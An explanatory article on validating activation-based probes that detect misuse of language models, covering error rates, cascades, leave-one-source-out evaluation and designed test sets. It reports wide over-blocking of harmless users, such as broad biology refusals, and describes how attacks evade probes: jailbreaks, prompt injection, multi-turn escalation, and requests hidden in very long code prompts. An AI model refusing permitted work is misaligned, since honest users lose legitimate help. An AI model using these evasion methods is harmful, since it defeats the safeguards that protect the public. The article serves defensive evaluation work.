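# Validating activation-based misuse detectors before they block requests

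## What is an activation-based misuse detector, and what must be shown before it blocks anything?

An activation-based misuse detector is a small classifier, called a probe, that scores exchanges with a large language model for harmful use. It uses the numbers that the model computes internally while processing the text, not the text itself. Companies that run language models use probes, alongside other safeguards, to catch people who want help with building biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. They also train the models to refuse such requests, but people still get past this training with jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or arranging a request so that the model answers it.

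Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have described their probes in some detail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind uses against cyberattack requests to its Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since used the design in the cybersecurity safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. According to SC Media, these safeguards screen internal activations first, and a separate classifier makes the final decision.

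A flag from such a system can lead to a refusal that no person has checked, so before a probe blocks anything, its developer needs to know how often it will block harmless users and how often it will let harmful ones through on traffic the developer does not control.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token, which is a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a large model. These vectors are the activations. They hold rich information about the model's computations, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a person can't understand them by looking at the raw numbers. In ordinary operation, they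 are intermediate results that are "used, then discarded" (Anthropic, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*).

A linear probe turns an activation vector into a single number. Let x be the vector, with d entries. The probe has a weight for each entry, which together form a vector w, and one further number b, the bias. It computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and passes the result through the sigmoid function,

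p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If p lies above a chosen threshold τ, the probe flags the exchange. A toy case with three entries shows the arithmetic. With x = (2, 1, 0.5), w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) and b = −1, z comes to 0.7 and p to about 0.67. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this exchange and a threshold of 0.9 would let it pass.

To train the weights w and the bias b, the developer collects exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, runs the language model over them and stores the activations. An optimisation procedure then adjusts w and b until p is high on the harmful examples and low on the harmless ones. The language model itself does not change. The resulting score looks like a probability, but it should be checked before it is treated as one, because a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such exchanges are harmful.

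An exchange has many tokens and therefore many activation vectors, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them. The simplest linear probe that Kramár and colleagues test averages over all tokens. Cunningham and colleagues need to decide while the model is still writing its answer, so they compute a score at each token and keep a running average, which prevents one odd token from triggering a flag. They also join the activations of all layers into one vector. Other probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. All of these designs compare a score with a threshold, and the same validation questions apply to each.

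Training fits the weights to whatever pattern in the activations separates the two sets of examples, and nothing in the formula ties that pattern to harm. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a probe for conversations in which serious harm was at stake, then wrote tricky prompts for it by hand. In one, a person had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and asked whether that was very wrong. The probe scored the prompt as high-stakes, but scored it as low-stakes when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

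### Why developers want probes

The obvious alternative is to have a second language model judge every exchange. That works, but it is expensive. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running the service. A smaller monitor costs less, but the added cost is still noticeable. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the example of using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which adds roughly 25% to the computation. They give a figure of 0.1% for a linear probe, which they call illustrative because the true figure depends on confidential details of the model.

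The probe takes little additional compute because it uses activations the model already produces, adding only a multiplication and an addition per entry. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running one token through a separate model of 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

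Only someone with access to a model's internals can build a probe. The probe's weights fit the activations of that one model, so a new model needs a new probe. We can infer that the new probe needs its own validation, however well the old one did.

### Error rates, and why rare misuse makes them hard to read

The probe takes so little compute that a developer can score every exchange, and at that volume even a small error rate produces many errors. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the probe flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful exchanges that it does not flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate. The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that the probe flags, and precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share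 of all exchanges that are harmful.

Take an invented service with 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its probe has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, which sounds respectable. One day's traffic then looks like this, in round numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

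The probe raises about 10,090 flags and 90 of them are right, so its precision is about 0.9%. For every harmful exchange that it catches, it flags 111 harmless ones. In general, with base rate π, miss rate m and false positive rate f,

precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so precision depends mostly on f. Halving the miss rate to 5% would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.94%. To make half of the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.0009%, or 90 wrong flags a day.

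The same probe would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half of the examples are harmful. Such balanced test sets are common because a test needs enough positive examples, and McKenzie and colleagues used them. A developer can infer almost nothing about live traffic from precision on a balanced set. The false positive rate and the miss rate carry over better, but only to the extent that the test examples resemble real requests.

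Developers mostly do not publish how rare misuse is in practice, and may not know. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of production traffic, and Kramár and colleagues cite the rarity of attacks as a reason for penalising false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. *Beyond the Prompt*, from the data company Snowflake, reports low precision for a detector that searches records of AI agents' actions for dangerous activity rather than probing a model's activations. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from internal use. They confirmed 21 detections, judged 561 to be authorised engineering and security work, and found the rest unclear. Counting only the confirmed cases as correct, precision was 3.4%. Snowflake measured this before allowing the detector to block anything.

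### What a flag sets off

The harm from 10,000 wrong flags a day depends on what the system does with each flag. If it only logs them, they take up some storage, the user notices nothing, and the developer gains a record to study.

A flag can also send the exchange to a second classifier that uses more computation. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the first classifier screens everything and passes on only suspicious exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the first stage can flag much more harmless traffic than would otherwise be tolerable, because a wrong flag triggers one extra run of the second classifier instead of a refusal. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the total computation as that of the first stage plus f times that of the second, where f is the share of harmless exchanges passed on. Their illustrative figures are 0.1% of the main model's computation for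 the probe and 25% for a large second classifier. With the invented false positive rate of 0.1%, the total is 0.125%. Even if the probe escalated 5% of harmless traffic, the total would be only 1.35%.

If the second classifier clears 99% of the harmless exchanges that reach it and confirms 90% of the harmful ones, 100 wrong flags and 81 right ones remain of the original 10,090, and precision rises from 0.9% to 45%. But the system now misses 19 of the 100 harmful exchanges, up from 10 with the probe alone. The 99% clearance rate may also be optimistic, because the only harmless exchanges that reach the second classifier are those the probe flagged as harmful. And the second classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses, which gives an attacker a reason to target the probe, the weaker stage.

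Designs differ in how much they leave to the second stage. Kramár and colleagues use a probe with two thresholds. The probe passes exchanges that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. The section on introducing blocking covers how real cascades perform.

Human review requires far more resources. At five minutes a case, 10,000 wrong flags take about 830 hours, a full working day for roughly a hundred people. They would spend nearly all of that time on the conversations of users who had done nothing wrong, so reviewers need a way to rank the flags. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method at Anthropic, which uses a prompt rather than a probe. After each response, an added instruction directs Claude to assess the conversation and give it a priority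 score for human review.

At the last step, the flag stops the answer, and the user loses it. Fortune (2026) distinguishes flagging from blocking in its account of Anthropic's cybersecurity probes. It reports that the probes flag possible misuse in real time, and it describes the power to block traffic as an expansion of the company's enforcement. Blocking varies in severity. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a flagged cybersecurity request is by default rerun on a less capable model, with a notice to the user. If the user has switched that off, the conversation pauses instead. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, software developers who call the models directly get a response marked as a refusal and can usually retry the request on another Claude model.

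Wrong refusals mainly affect people whose honest work resembles misuse, such as security engineers and biologists, and the same person may run into them every day. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic writes that it expected many false positives and much frustration when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It uses the term "safety margin" for the requests it blocks as a precaution even though they are very probably harmless. The classifiers it used for Fable 5 are small AI systems, which it does not describe as probes, but any detector that blocks requests involves the same tradeoff between preventing misuse and refusing honest users.

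### The stages of validation

No single test can settle both error rates. Live traffic contains too few attacks to measure misses, and a crowd of hired attackers is no guide to how ordinary users will fare. Validation therefore runs through several stages, each of which addresses a different doubt:

1. Held-out sources: the probe may have picked up the habits of particular datasets, so that it fails on harmful requests from an origin absent from its training.
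2. Designed test sets: the probe may break on kinds of input that training did not cover, such as very long prompts, or on hard negatives, which are harmless requests that look like harmful ones.
3. Red-team rounds: people or programs that set out to get harmful answers past the safeguards may find a way that no fixed test set contains.
4. Shadow mode, in which the probe scores live traffic and nobody acts on the scores: the false positive rate from the laboratory may not hold for real users.
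5. Staged blocking: refusals may have effects that silent scoring cannot show, because users and attackers change their behaviour once they meet them.

Published work documents most of these separately. Kramár and colleagues describe a range of designed test sets, including some kinds they excluded from training, and Cunningham and colleagues report red-teaming and a shadow deployment. The order is an engineering inference, not an established standard. It starts with the tests that need the fewest resources and don't affect users, so that obvious defects in a probe show up before they affect anyone outside the company. Anthropic partly reversed this order with Fable 5's biology safeguards, blocking broadly from the first day and narrowing the block as its classifier improved.

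## What does holding out a whole data source reveal that an ordinary test split hides?

The usual way to test a classifier is to train it on a random part of the labelled examples and test it on the rest. Five-fold cross-validation splits the examples randomly into fifths and tests on each fifth in turn, after training on the other four. Both methods measure how well a probe does on more examples like those in its training data. After launch, the probe will also have to classify requests from sources that aren't in the dataset. A random split can't measure how well it does on those, because every source in the test set is also in the training set. Leave-one-source-out evaluation instead trains the probe on all the sources but one and tests it on the one left out.

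Most published comparisons of the two methods use the AUC, short for area under the curve. The curve plots the share of harmful examples caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. With n₊ harmful examples scored s₁, s₂, … and n₋ harmless ones scored t₁, t₂, …,

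AUC = (1 / n₊n₋) · Σᵢ Σⱼ c(sᵢ, tⱼ),

where c is 1 if sᵢ is greater than tⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. The AUC depends neither on the threshold nor on the base rate, which makes it handy for comparing probes, but for the same reason a good AUC guarantees little about the one threshold a developer will use.

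### Why a random split flatters a probe

Suppose a developer has two sources, a thousand harmful requests from a red team and a thousand harmless office emails. The emails have subject lines and signatures and the requests don't. A probe that responds only to email formatting will label every example correctly, including those in a random test split, because the test emails have the same formatting. The same probe would label a harmful request as harmless if it were pasted into an email. When every source is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, a probe can get every label right just by recognising the source.

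In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen probes, two on each of seven open models. Each probe's training data combined Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, with one of two harmful datasets. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on random test splits. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that was absent from training, the best probe flagged 30.5% of the requests and the worst flagged none.

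Two further experiments suggest why. A classifier that only counts words and short word sequences, without using a language model, scored between 84% and 100% on random splits, so a high score there doesn't show that a probe has found anything deeper in the activations. The team also had GPT-4o replace the prompts' harmful content with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless questions. After GPT-4o also reworded the questions, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly.

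So these probes had fitted the phrasing of the harmful datasets. But each label came from only one source, so the probes could not learn to separate phrasing from harm. This evidence does not support Wang and colleagues' broader conclusion that probing in general captures shallow patterns. A probe trained on many sources has more chance to fit what they have in common, and leave-one-source-out evaluation measures how much that helps.

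### The procedure

With K sources, the evaluation runs as follows.

1. Assign every labelled example, harmful or harmless, to exactly one source.
2. For each source in turn:
   - put the source aside and train a new probe on the other K − 1;
   - score every example of the absent source with this probe;
   - record the miss rate if the source has harmful examples, the false positive rate if it has harmless ones, and the AUC if it has both.
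3. List the K results one by one, starting with the worst.
4. Train the final probe on all K sources.

Each pass through step 2 is one fold. Anything that uses data, such as scaling the activations or choosing the layer, should be done inside the fold. Otherwise, information about the held-out source leaks into its own test. This is good practice throughout machine learning, but published work does not always follow it.

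The method requires training K extra probes, but this takes little compute because the language model doesn't change, so the developer computes the activations once and reuses them. Fomin (2026) reports in *When Benchmarks Lie* that each fold takes minutes with logistic regression. He took the idea from research on domain generalisation, where leaving out one domain at a time is an established protocol, applied it to datasets of malicious prompts, and called it "leave-one-dataset-out".

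### Fomin's experiment with 18 datasets

Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 examples, 47% of them harmful. The harmful examples include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to get a secret password out of a model, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email or a tool's output to hijack a model that is working for somebody else. He merged two datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17 sources to hold out. Six are entirely harmful, five entirely harmless and six mixed. The main probe is a logistic regression, the linear probe with a sigmoid from the previous section. Its input is the last-layer activation vector of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, at the end of the user's message.

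The probe's AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation but 0.912 when whole sources were held out of training. Out of a thousand pairs of one harmful and one harmless example, the probe would rank 4 in the wrong order in the first case and 88 in the second. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, but these didn't reveal the problem either. The AUC on them was 0.997, because their examples come from the same sources as the training data.

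On three other models, the gap was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B (though the two AUCs printed for Qwen-3.5-2B, 0.998 and 0.829, differ by 16.9). In cross-validation, the AUCs of all four models were within 0.003 of each other, so a developer using it to choose between them would have seen almost no difference. For the three other models, Fomin picked the layer that did best on held-out sources, so their held-out figures are, if anything, slightly too high.

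The results for single sources vary far more than the totals. These are for Llama-3.1-8B at a threshold of 0.5:

| Source left out | Contents | Examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | injections in tool output | 1,054 harmful | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | plain harmful requests | 520 harmful | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | password extraction | 10,114 harmful | 79.4% |
| LLMail | injections in emails | 9,998 harmful | 71.4% |
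| Yanismiraoui | multilingual jailbreaks | 1,034 harmful | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests, some with context | 400 harmful | 42.8% |
| Enron | office emails | 10,000 harmless | 17.4% |
| 10k Prompts | varied user prompts | 9,924 harmless | 7.6% |
| Dolly | ordinary instructions | 10,000 harmless | 0.4% |

For a harmful source, the share flagged is the recall. The probe's recall was 42.8% on HarmBench but about 90% on AdvBench, although Fomin puts both in the same category. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe that catches harmful requests in one dataset will catch them in another. Results also don't reliably carry over between models. Recall on InjecAgent fell from 98.9% to 0% when Fomin used Qwen-3.5-2B instead.

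The gap also appears in mixed sources, so it doesn't come entirely from the one-class sources, where recognising the dataset gives away the label. Over five of the six mixed sources, the gap was 12.5 points. (Fomin left out the sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of it is harmful.) On Jayavibhav, which is half harmful, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% when the whole dataset was absent from training. Even in a mixed dataset, a probe can fit the habits of whoever wrote the harmful examples. The datasets probably also use different definitions of harmful, in which case part of the loss comes from inconsistent labels and no probe could avoid it. Fomin does not separate these two effects.

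The 8 to 16 points are not a reliable estimate for a misuse probe, because much of the data in *When Benchmarks Lie* concerns prompt injection, where the victim is usually the person using the model. Only 920 of its 105,000 examples, under 1%, come from the two datasets of plain harmful requests. It is also a workshop paper by a single author at Zenity, a security company. However, its HarmBench result is directly relevant to misuse, and Wang and colleagues, a university team, found even lower recall on HarmBench after training on much narrower data.

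### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin trained a second classifier on the same activations to identify which dataset each example came from. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. So the activations contain the information a probe would need to use the shortcut.

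It is harder to establish whether the probe relies on dataset-specific signals. Fomin examined the 50 features with the largest weights in a probe built on the autoencoder's features, and found 14 that lost at least half their weight when he left out one of the datasets. But deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features took their place, so he does not claim that these features cause the gap between ordinary and held-out test results.

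He then tried seven standard remedies. The figures below show how many percentage points each one changed the overall result with sources held out. All but the last are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Training the probe so that a second network cannot name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving examples from large datasets less weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
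| The same, in inverse proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Deleting 22 dataset-dependent features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of these methods comes near closing the gap of 8.4 points. The most informative failure was removing the directions that identify a dataset, which raised recall on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered recall on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of what identifies a dataset evidently also helps to identify harm, so a developer can't remove all of the first without losing some of the second. Fomin describes his tuning of these methods as reasonable but not exhaustive, so better settings may exist.

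A later paper from the same company, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), reports partial success. David and Fomin append a short instruction to the user's message that asks the model to classify the input, and the probe reads the activations at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the user's answer doesn't change. They held out each of 13 benchmarks in turn on three models. Averaged over the nine benchmarks with harmful examples, the AUC rose by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma, but by only 0.6 on Qwen. On Llama, the AUC for HarmBench rose from 80.9 to 91.1. Asking the model to sort inputs into "A" and "B" raised the AUC about as much, even though that instruction didn't mention malice. The gain is also smaller when the baseline has a neutral instruction appended than when it has none. The method is easy to try, but it leaves a good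 part of the problem unsolved.

### The repetition with 29 datasets

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) mainly studies how typos affect probes, but it also repeats the held-out evaluation on Llama-3.1-8B, comparing five probe designs on 29 datasets with 168,440 examples. Seven of the datasets contain both classes, so each of those seven has its own AUC.

| Probe | Mean AUC over the 7 mixed sources (± standard deviation) | Accuracy over all sources |
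|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token of the message | 0.814 ± 0.164 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.863 ± 0.127 | 80.0% |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | 0.844 ± 0.131 | 79.8% |
| Attention: all tokens, with learned weights | 0.918 ± 0.057 | 81.0% |
| MultiMax: picks out the highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 ± 0.084 | 82.1% |

The paper compares its best held-out AUC, 0.918, with 0.998 in cross-validation. This understates the loss because the figures come from different probes. The 0.918 is for the attention probe, the best of the five, and the 0.998 is for the linear probe. The linear probe's mean AUC on held-out sources is 0.814, a drop of 0.184, though this covers only seven sources. The paper also repeats earlier work with an overlapping team and many of the same datasets, so it is not an independent check.

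The spread in scores matters as much as the average. The linear probe's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.0001 across the five cross-validation folds and 0.164 across the seven held-out sources. The first figure shows only that random fifths of one collection resemble each other, but a developer who looked at it alone would think the measurement extremely precise.

Every design failed on some sources. All five probes flagged at least 97% of APIGen-MT, which consists of harmless conversations in which a model uses tools. On xLAM, another harmless tool-use dataset, the linear probe flagged 93% and the attention probe 0.5%. On InjecAgent, the linear probe caught every injection, while MultiMax caught 6.6% despite having the best accuracy overall. On HarmBench, the linear probe's recall was 43.0%, nearly the same as in Fomin's experiment, and MultiMax's was 68.2%. David and colleagues attribute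 the worst failures to scores that drift on unfamiliar kinds of text. Another possible reason is that AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which also involve tools, consist almost entirely of attacks, so the probes may have learned to treat tool use itself as a sign of harm. The paper doesn't test this. Either way, a developer who launched one of these probes on a service for software agents would have blocked nearly all of some customers' ordinary traffic, despite having measured an AUC of 0.998.

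### How to read the results

An average over sources depends on which datasets it includes and how large they are. HarmBench makes up 400 of Fomin's 105,034 examples. If the probe had missed all of them instead of 57%, the overall accuracy of 81.8% would have dropped by less than 0.2 points. Large harmless sources that are easy to classify, such as Dolly, raise the average. Real requests do not arrive in these proportions, and attackers who find a kind of request that the probe misses will keep using it. The worst fold is therefore a better guide to what could go wrong than the mean.

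But a probe can score badly on a very small source by chance, and one of the 29 has only 25 examples. The lowest score also tends to drop as a developer tests more sources. A bad result is first a reason to read the examples, which may be mislabelled or outside the probe's purpose. For example, a misuse probe that misses injections in emails may be working as intended. To avoid explaining away every bad result afterwards, the developer can decide in advance which sources count and what result each must reach. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's preprint about a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, comes close to this by including leave-one-dataset-out evaluation in a set of diagnostics, most of which have a numerical pass mark.

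A probe can have a high AUC on a source and still miss most of its attacks at a low false positive rate. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless examples, David and Fomin's probe without the added instruction caught only 18% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, a jailbreak dataset, although its AUC there was 0.917. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern across twelve families of jailbreak for four detectors that use a model's internals. They recommend reporting the share of attacks caught in each family at a stated low false positive rate, with the AUC as a supplement. The best threshold also differs from source to source (see the section on thresholds).

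AUC compares harmful examples with harmless ones, so it can't be computed within a source that has only one class, and 22 of the 29 sources have only one. At a particular threshold, an entirely harmful source still gives a recall, and an entirely harmless one gives a false positive rate. David and Fomin compute an AUC for each source with harmful examples by ranking those examples against one shared pool of harmless ones. This gave all nine such sources an AUC, when only four would otherwise have had one. They caution that offsets between folds make the absolute values unreliable, so their method is better for comparing probe designs than for judging a single probe.

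Those offsets also affect the pooled AUC, which the researcher computes from the held-out scores of all K folds together. For example, one mixed source might have harmless examples that score 0.1 and 0.2 and harmful ones that score 0.3 and 0.4, while a second has harmless examples at 0.6 and 0.7 and harmful ones at 0.8 and 0.9. Each source has an AUC of 1, but when the scores are pooled, only 12 of the 16 harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. In *Latent Undertow*, the attention probe had a mean AUC of 0.918 and a pooled AUC of 0.810 over the same seven sources.

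Part of such a drop is real. If one deployed probe gives harmless tool conversations higher scores than harmful chat messages, no single threshold will work for both. But the K folds use K different probes, and their scores may differ in scale for reasons that wouldn't affect a single probe. One reason is that the balance of harmful and harmless training examples changes between folds. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows how strong this effect can be when each fold leaves out one example. Removing a harmful example slightly raises the share of harmless ones in the training data, so the new classifier gives slightly lower scores just when the test example is harmful. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

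Holding out a whole source can shift the class balance much further. In Fomin's collection, about 39% of the training examples are harmful when BIPIA is held out and about 52% when Dolly is. He gives the two classes equal total weight in every fold, which should cancel most of this effect. Other differences between the probes remain, and his headline figure of 0.912 is a pooled AUC. Austin and colleagues instead remove training examples of the opposite class until every fold has the same balance. The simplest precaution is to compute the AUC within each source rather than across sources, although this gives noisier figures for small sources.

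The K results describe test probes that each lack one source, but the developer deploys only the probe from step 4, which is trained on every source. None of the K sources can therefore test that probe fairly. The evaluation estimates how well a probe trained this way does on a source missing from its training data. With 29 sources, each test probe has nearly the same training data as the final one, so the estimate is reasonable. With three sources, each test probe lacks about a third of the data, so the final probe will probably do better than the estimate.

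More training data does not always help. When Fomin left out whole categories of attack, recall on LLMail rose by 9.9 points with the other two injection datasets also missing from training. Tehabsim and colleagues swapped some of the reference examples behind a detector and found that better coverage of one attack family could mean worse coverage of others. A developer who wants direct evidence about the final probe can keep one or two sources out of all development, including the choice of layer and design, and test on them once at the end. This suggestion is an inference from general machine learning practice, and following it leaves less data for training.

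### What counts as a source

A test on a held-out source is only as strict as the separation between the sources. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a detector trained on one public dataset of jailbreaks and tested on prompts from a different collection, but the training dataset had taken its jailbreaks from that same collection. Even if all the test prompts are new, they share an origin with the training prompts, so the result will be more like one from a random split than one from an unfamiliar source.

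Fomin's category experiment shows how much a related source can hide. Accuracy across AdvBench and HarmBench was 71.1% when they were held out one at a time, but 44.6% when both were held out together, because training on either one had helped with the other. For jailbreaks and injections, holding out the whole category instead of one dataset at a time lowered accuracy by only about one point, so the datasets in those categories helped each other much less.

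Duplicate examples can also distort test results. Fomin found that 10.5% of his examples had an exact duplicate in another dataset. All of these examples were harmless, so they could only have made the false positive rates look lower than they were. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), which tests a system for screening the tool calls of AI agents, groups prompts by lineage to keep each original and its near-copies on the same side of the split.

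For a developer's own data, the sensible rule is to group together examples whose shared origin could make them look alike. Ten thousand harmful requests that a language model wrote from one set of instructions are one source, even if they cover forty topics. Two rounds with the same red-teamers probably are too. Harmless data needs the same treatment, as APIGen-MT shows, so each product or type of customer should be held out in turn. Fomin suggests checking the groups with the classifier that identifies which dataset an example came from. If it keeps confusing two supposed sources, holding out only one of them is a weak test. When in doubt, the developer can run the evaluation with both fine and coarse groups and give more weight to the coarse result.

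### What a held-out source cannot stand for

Holding out each source in turn still tests a probe only on the sources the developer has. Fomin notes that if those datasets don't resemble live traffic, the held-out results may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Public benchmarks contain mostly short, self-contained prompts with clear labels, while real conversations are longer and messier. A probe could pass the test on every held-out source and still wrongly flag a customer whose kind of work appears in none of them.

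The other limit is that the evaluation tests a probe on a fixed collection from elsewhere, not on attackers who adapt to it. Fomin warns that a probe with a small gap may still fail against attacks designed to evade it. People wrote the jailbreaks in a public dataset to get past some other system, with no feedback from this probe. An attacker facing this probe can revise a refused request one change at a time until it gets through, and no held-out source contains those attempts.

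## How should the remaining test sets differ from the training data?

Leave-one-source-out evaluation covers only the differences between a developer's datasets. But before launch, the developer already knows about other differences between training and use. Users paste whole codebases into a prompt, attackers spread a request over several messages, and security engineers ask how attacks work so they can stop them. The developer can build a test set for each of these cases and measure the detector's error on each set separately.

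The most detailed published example is the set of tests that Kramár and colleagues built for their cyberattack probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used a training set to fit the probe's weights, a validation set to make later choices such as the threshold, and a test set to measure the result. No prompt appears in more than one set.

### Nine kinds of error

The team defined four false positive rates and five miss rates, each for a different kind of exchange. It decided whether each kind would appear in the probe's training data, in its validation data or only in the test data.

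| Kind of exchange | Error | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | false positives | yes | yes | yes |
| Short hard negatives | false positives | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | false positives | yes | no | yes |
| Very long harmless prompts | false positives | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | misses | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | misses | yes | no | yes |
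| Attacks in very long prompts | misses | no | no | yes |
| Known jailbreaks | misses | no | no | yes |
| Automated red-team prompts | misses | no | no | yes |

Only short ordinary requests and short attacks appear in all three sets, and the ordinary requests differ between sets. The training traffic comes from one Google product, and the validation and test traffic from another. The validation set has only non-coding prompts and the test set only coding prompts, so the threshold can't be fitted to the kind of prompt in the test. Coding prompts are also harder to classify, because they look more like requests for help with a cyberattack than ordinary chat does. The false positive rate therefore applies to coding prompts, not to all of Gemini's traffic.

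Hard negatives and multi-turn conversations appear in training but not in validation, so the probe learned from such examples but the threshold was set without them. The other four kinds appear only in the test. Long prompts were left out of training because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the chips used, and working around that made training 22 times as expensive.

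Most of these test sets are synthetic. The multi-turn attacks begin with innocent or ambiguous questions and escalate until the request is openly malicious, while the multi-turn hard negatives develop similarly but never become malicious. To make a long harmless prompt, the team took a short coding request and asked Gemini to name related GitHub repositories. The team then added code from the permissively licensed repositories before or after the request until the prompt was close to Gemini's context limit. These prompts average over 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request is at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

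The jailbreak set contains the short attacks from the test set, modified with published tricks such as adding a string of characters to the end. For the automated red-team set, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each attack inside a story (see the section on red-team rounds).

### What the average hides

The results below are for three probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model that the team prompted to classify the same exchanges. The attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens, with learned weights. The second column shows results for the same design with long prompts added to its training data. The selected probe, which the team chose for further experiments, takes such averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

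| Error rate | Attention | Attention, trained on long prompts | Selected probe | Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: short ordinary | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| False positives: short hard negatives | 10.07% | 7.04% | 6.71% | 25.50% |
| False positives: multi-turn hard negatives | 3.28% | 4.92% | 11.48% | 14.75% |
| False positives: long harmless | 0.0% | 1.17% | 1.23% | 0.2% |
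| Misses: short attacks | 9.98% | 9.40% | 8.58% | 11.37% |
| Misses: multi-turn attacks | 35.91% | 29.34% | 26.25% | 27.41% |
| Misses: long attacks | 87.88% | 1.34% | 3.03% | 55.41% |
| Misses: known jailbreaks | 2.40% | 3.33% | 2.41% | 10.64% |
| Misses: automated red-team | 43.39% | 35.50% | 42.46% | 41.76% |
| Overall error | 3.53% | 2.38% | 2.64% | 3.71% |

The attention probe misses 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of attacks in very long prompts, but its overall error is still lower than Flash Lite's. A developer who chose between the two by overall error would launch a probe that an attacker could defeat nearly nine times out of ten by pasting in a large amount of code.

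The overall error is a weighted average in which false positives on ordinary traffic count far more than misses (the next section gives the weights), so a probe that rarely flags harmless traffic can have a low overall error even if it does badly elsewhere. The effect was even stronger with an earlier set of weights, also reported in the paper, under which the attention probe ranked third out of fifteen classifiers despite missing 92.21% of long attacks. Calculating the overall errors directly from the printed rates and weights doesn't reproduce the printed values, so it is hard to say exactly how much each condition contributes.

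A conventional test would not have shown the problem either. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public classification datasets, using Gemma 2 9B with no shift between training and test data, and the attention probe performed at or near the top.

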